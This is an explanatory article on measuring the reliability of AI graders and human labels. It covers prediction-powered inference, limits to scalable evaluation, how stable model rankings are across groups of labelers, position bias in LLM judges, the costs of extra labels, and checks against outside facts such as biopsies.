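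Developers often measure agreement between people on even fewer items. Au and Noronha (2026), in *Beyond Social Pressure*, tested whether chatbots give up their positions when faced with philosophical arguments. Their judge agreed with a person on 77.6% of 152 items, while two people agreed with each other on 70% of 30 items. They conclude that the main source of error is ambiguity in the labels, not a systematic fault in the judge. But the interval for the 70% runs from about 52% to 83%, so two people could still agree more often than the judge and a person do.

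Grader scores are cheap, so several methods combine a small number of human labels with a large number of scores. The aim is usually to estimate how good an AI system is, such as the share of its answers that are acceptable. One of these methods is prediction-powered inference:

estimate = average grader score on the unlabeled answers + average of (human label − grader score) on the labeled answers

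Suppose a grader accepts 70% of a system's 10,000 answers. On 200 other answers that people also labeled, the grader accepts 72% and people accept 64%. The grader's acceptance rate is 8 points too high on the labeled answers, so subtracting 8 points from 70% gives an estimate of 62% for the system.

The grader's average mistake cancels out, but the 200 labels still limit the precision. With an unlimited supply of grader scores, the labels are worth at most

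number of labels / (1 − correlation²)

where the correlation is between the grader's scores and the labels. A correlation of 0.5 makes 200 labels worth about 267, and doubling their value takes a correlation of about 0.71.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a grader cannot do better than this doubling if it is no more accurate at the task than the system it grades. The reason is easiest to see when the grader answers two-choice questions itself and marks the system wrong whenever their answers differ. One of the two must be right each time they differ, so if the grader is no more accurate than the system, at least half of the answers it marks wrong are correct. With that many correct answers marked wrong, the square of the correlation cannot exceed one half.

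In the best such case, the interval from 200 labels shrinks from ±6 points to about ±4. Dorner and colleagues usually found smaller gains. On MT-Bench and on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the effective number of labels more than doubled only when leading models graded much weaker ones. But developers most need help with their newest systems, which are the most likely to be better than the grader.

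Other methods use the labeled items to estimate the grader's two error rates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses them to adjust the standard that a system has to meet. Suppose that a system may fail on at most 10% of requests, and that the grader flags 80% of real failures and 5% of acceptable answers. A system that fails exactly 10% of the time would have

0.80 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 12.5%

of its answers flagged, so 12.5% becomes the limit for the grader's scores. In practice the developer also has to allow for uncertainty in the two rates.

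*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lets the grader's error rates differ between groups of answers, since a grader may be reliable on simple answers but not on technical ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calculates when a corrected grader gives a more precise result than human labels alone. The advantage is largest when the grader is accurate and about half of the answers are acceptable.

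All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth, so they estimate what the labelers would have said about the remaining answers. If the labelers accept false claims, the corrected figure will also count those claims as acceptable, no matter how many grader scores are used.

### When the ranking survives

Disagreement about individual items matters less if developers only want to know which AI system is best. Labelers' mistakes cancel out in the averages when they favor each system about equally often.

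Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, tested this by ranking the same models with labels from different groups of people. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts had judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. In MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and outside experts had judged some of the same pairs. The main comparison uses only pairs on which each group was unanimous, so that no rule for breaking ties could affect the result:

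| Dataset | Groups | Pairs | Groups gave different labels | Groups chose opposite winners | Order of the six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Experts and crowdworkers | 2,885 | 23.6% | 9.2% | Identical |
| MT-Bench | Authors and outside experts | 246 | 30.5% | 8.5% | Identical |

(The groups also gave different labels when one chose a winner and the other declared a tie.)

Crowdworkers and experts ranked the models in the same order partly by luck. Switching from crowdworkers to experts on MultiPref shifted the models' win rates, and the shifts had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. For the gap between any two models, the standard deviation was larger, 2.6 points, because both win rates could move. The two closest models were 0.8 points apart, so they had a 38% chance of changing places. The chance that at least one model would change rank was 28%.

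Longer rankings are more fragile because the models sit closer together. Ten models spread evenly over the same range would be 2.2 points apart, and each pair of neighbors would have about a 20% chance of swapping. With nine such pairs, the chance of at least one swap is roughly

1 − 0.8⁹ = 0.87

Jha's more exact figure is 0.86. For twenty models it is 0.9997.

These probabilities count any change, including swaps between nearly equal models, which may not matter. They also rest on shifts measured for only six models. Some of the shift is probably chance, since each group had only two people per pair, and even a second group of crowdworkers would not have produced exactly the same win rates.

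Ellen Voorhees reported a similar pattern in search engine tests in 2000. Using a different person's relevance labels changed the systems' scores but had little effect on their order. Jha's arithmetic suggests that the order may not hold for systems with close scores, even if it is stable for widely spaced ones.

Rankings are also less reliable when a grader's mistakes depend on which system it is grading. Dorner and colleagues give an extreme example in which a grader answers two-choice questions and marks the systems by its own answers. Every system correctly answers all the questions that the grader does, plus some more. Each additional correct answer differs from the grader's and is marked wrong, so the most accurate system ranks last.

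A grader that agrees with the correct marks 85% of the time could overrate or underrate a system by as much as 15 points. Without knowing more about the grader's mistakes, a developer could trust only differences of more than 30 points between two systems, while leading models often differ by two or three.

A stable ranking also doesn't make the labels safe for training or testing a grader, because both use the label on each item. Jha had three language models judge pairs from MultiPref. On the pairs where a judge gave the same verdict regardless of answer order, all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. The cause is unknown, but the models' training may have relied on crowdworkers' preferences. A judge's reported rate of agreement with people is therefore incomplete without a description of those people.

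The order of the answers had an even larger effect. When Jha swapped the two answers, the judges reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs. Running every pair in both orders exposes this problem without more human labels.

### What better labels cost

The most direct remedy is to buy more labels for each item. The table shows the expected effect on a 200-item test if each label is 83.9% accurate and mistakes are independent. The prices are based on the $9.17 per graded answer that the researchers in Rwanda paid senior doctors.

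| Method | Labels | Cost | Accuracy of the reference label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per item | 200 | $1,834 | 84% |
| Two labels, and a third if they differ | about 454 | $4,163 | 93% |
| Majority of three | 600 | $5,502 | 93% |
| Majority of five | 1,000 | $9,170 | 97% |
| Three labels, keeping only unanimous items | 600 | $5,502 | 99%, on about 119 items |

Calling in a third labeler only when the first two disagree gives the same reference labels as a majority of three, because a third vote can't change the result when the first two agree. It costs about a quarter less, but developers learn less about how divisive the items are. The votes are independent only if the third labeler doesn't see the earlier labels.

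Labeling more items is sometimes a better use of a budget than collecting more labels per item. Suppose a developer can afford 600 labels and wants to measure a grader whose true accuracy is 80%. With one label on each of 600 items, the corrected estimate has an interval of about ±5 points. With three labels on each of 200 items, the interval is about ±7 points. Li and colleagues cite a mathematical result that also favors labeling more items for some comparisons between two options.

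With single labels, however, the correction has to raise the grader's score by about 10 points, compared with only 4 for majorities of three. The estimate from single labels will therefore be further off if the assumed label accuracy is wrong. A reasonable compromise is to collect several labels for some items, to learn how often labelers disagree, and one label for the rest.

Adjudication by a senior expert or a panel can fix mistakes that a majority vote would keep, such as the tiny breast cancer that two of three panel members missed. But adjudicators bring their own standards, as the tie-breaker on the German melanoma panel did. A developer who keeps the original labels alongside the final decision can check whether a grader loses points for disagreeing with one person.

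When people reasonably prefer different answers, developers can have the grader predict the spread of labels, such as "70% would choose A". They then need to decide which items should get more labels. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) distinguishes items on which people disagree from items on which the grader's estimate of the spread is uncertain. More labels can correct the estimate in both cases, but they can't remove the disagreement between people.

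Lail tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs that each had 100 human labels. The grader started with 0 to 10 of those labels per pair, and each method then chose a tenth of the pairs to receive more. Choosing the pairs whose predictions were most uncertain for lack of information removed 15.0 units of error. Choosing the pairs whose predictions were most uncertain overall removed 8.2, because people were known to disagree on many of them. The simpler method of choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed 14.3, almost as much as the first.

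The grader's own confidence was not a useful guide to its accuracy. It averaged above 90 out of 100, although the grader's predictions differed from the human spread by about three times as much as sampling error would explain. A developer who wants to use predicted spreads therefore needs dozens of human labels on at least some items to check the predictions.

Another option is to abstain on disputed items. In testing, this means dropping them, which leaves very accurate labels if experts make mistakes independently, but the test then no longer covers the hard cases. It would lose two fifths of the items in the table above and half of those in MultiPref, where the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. Reporting separate scores for unanimous and disputed items keeps the hard cases in the test. In use, a grader can pass the disputed kinds of items to a person, which takes expert time but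 avoids presenting a close call as settled.

Developers need outside facts, such as a biopsy result or a measurement, to catch a mistake that nearly all labelers make. Huang and colleagues used both outside facts and expert criteria to evaluate scientific formulas that AI models had proposed. They checked how well each formula predicted data that the model hadn't seen, and had a judge run code to test whether the formula obeyed known scientific constraints.

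The two checks often disagreed. When one model's formula fit the data better than another's for the same problem, it was also more scientifically valid only 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half. In one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula included a peak that doesn't exist in nature. Checking against an outside fact can therefore expose a shared mistake about what that fact measures but still miss other faults that an expert would notice.

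A modest number of such facts can show whether a grader shares the labelers' mistakes. Suppose biopsies for 200 images show that the labels are wrong on 32 and the grader is wrong on 40. If the mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 6 images. If both are wrong on 16, the grader is repeating many of the labelers' mistakes, and the simple correction will overestimate its accuracy. The developer can instead correct scores on images without biopsies using the formula that includes c, with c set to 16/200, or 8%. This works only if the two sets of images are alike, and they often aren't, because doctors mostly order biopsies for patients whose images look suspicious.
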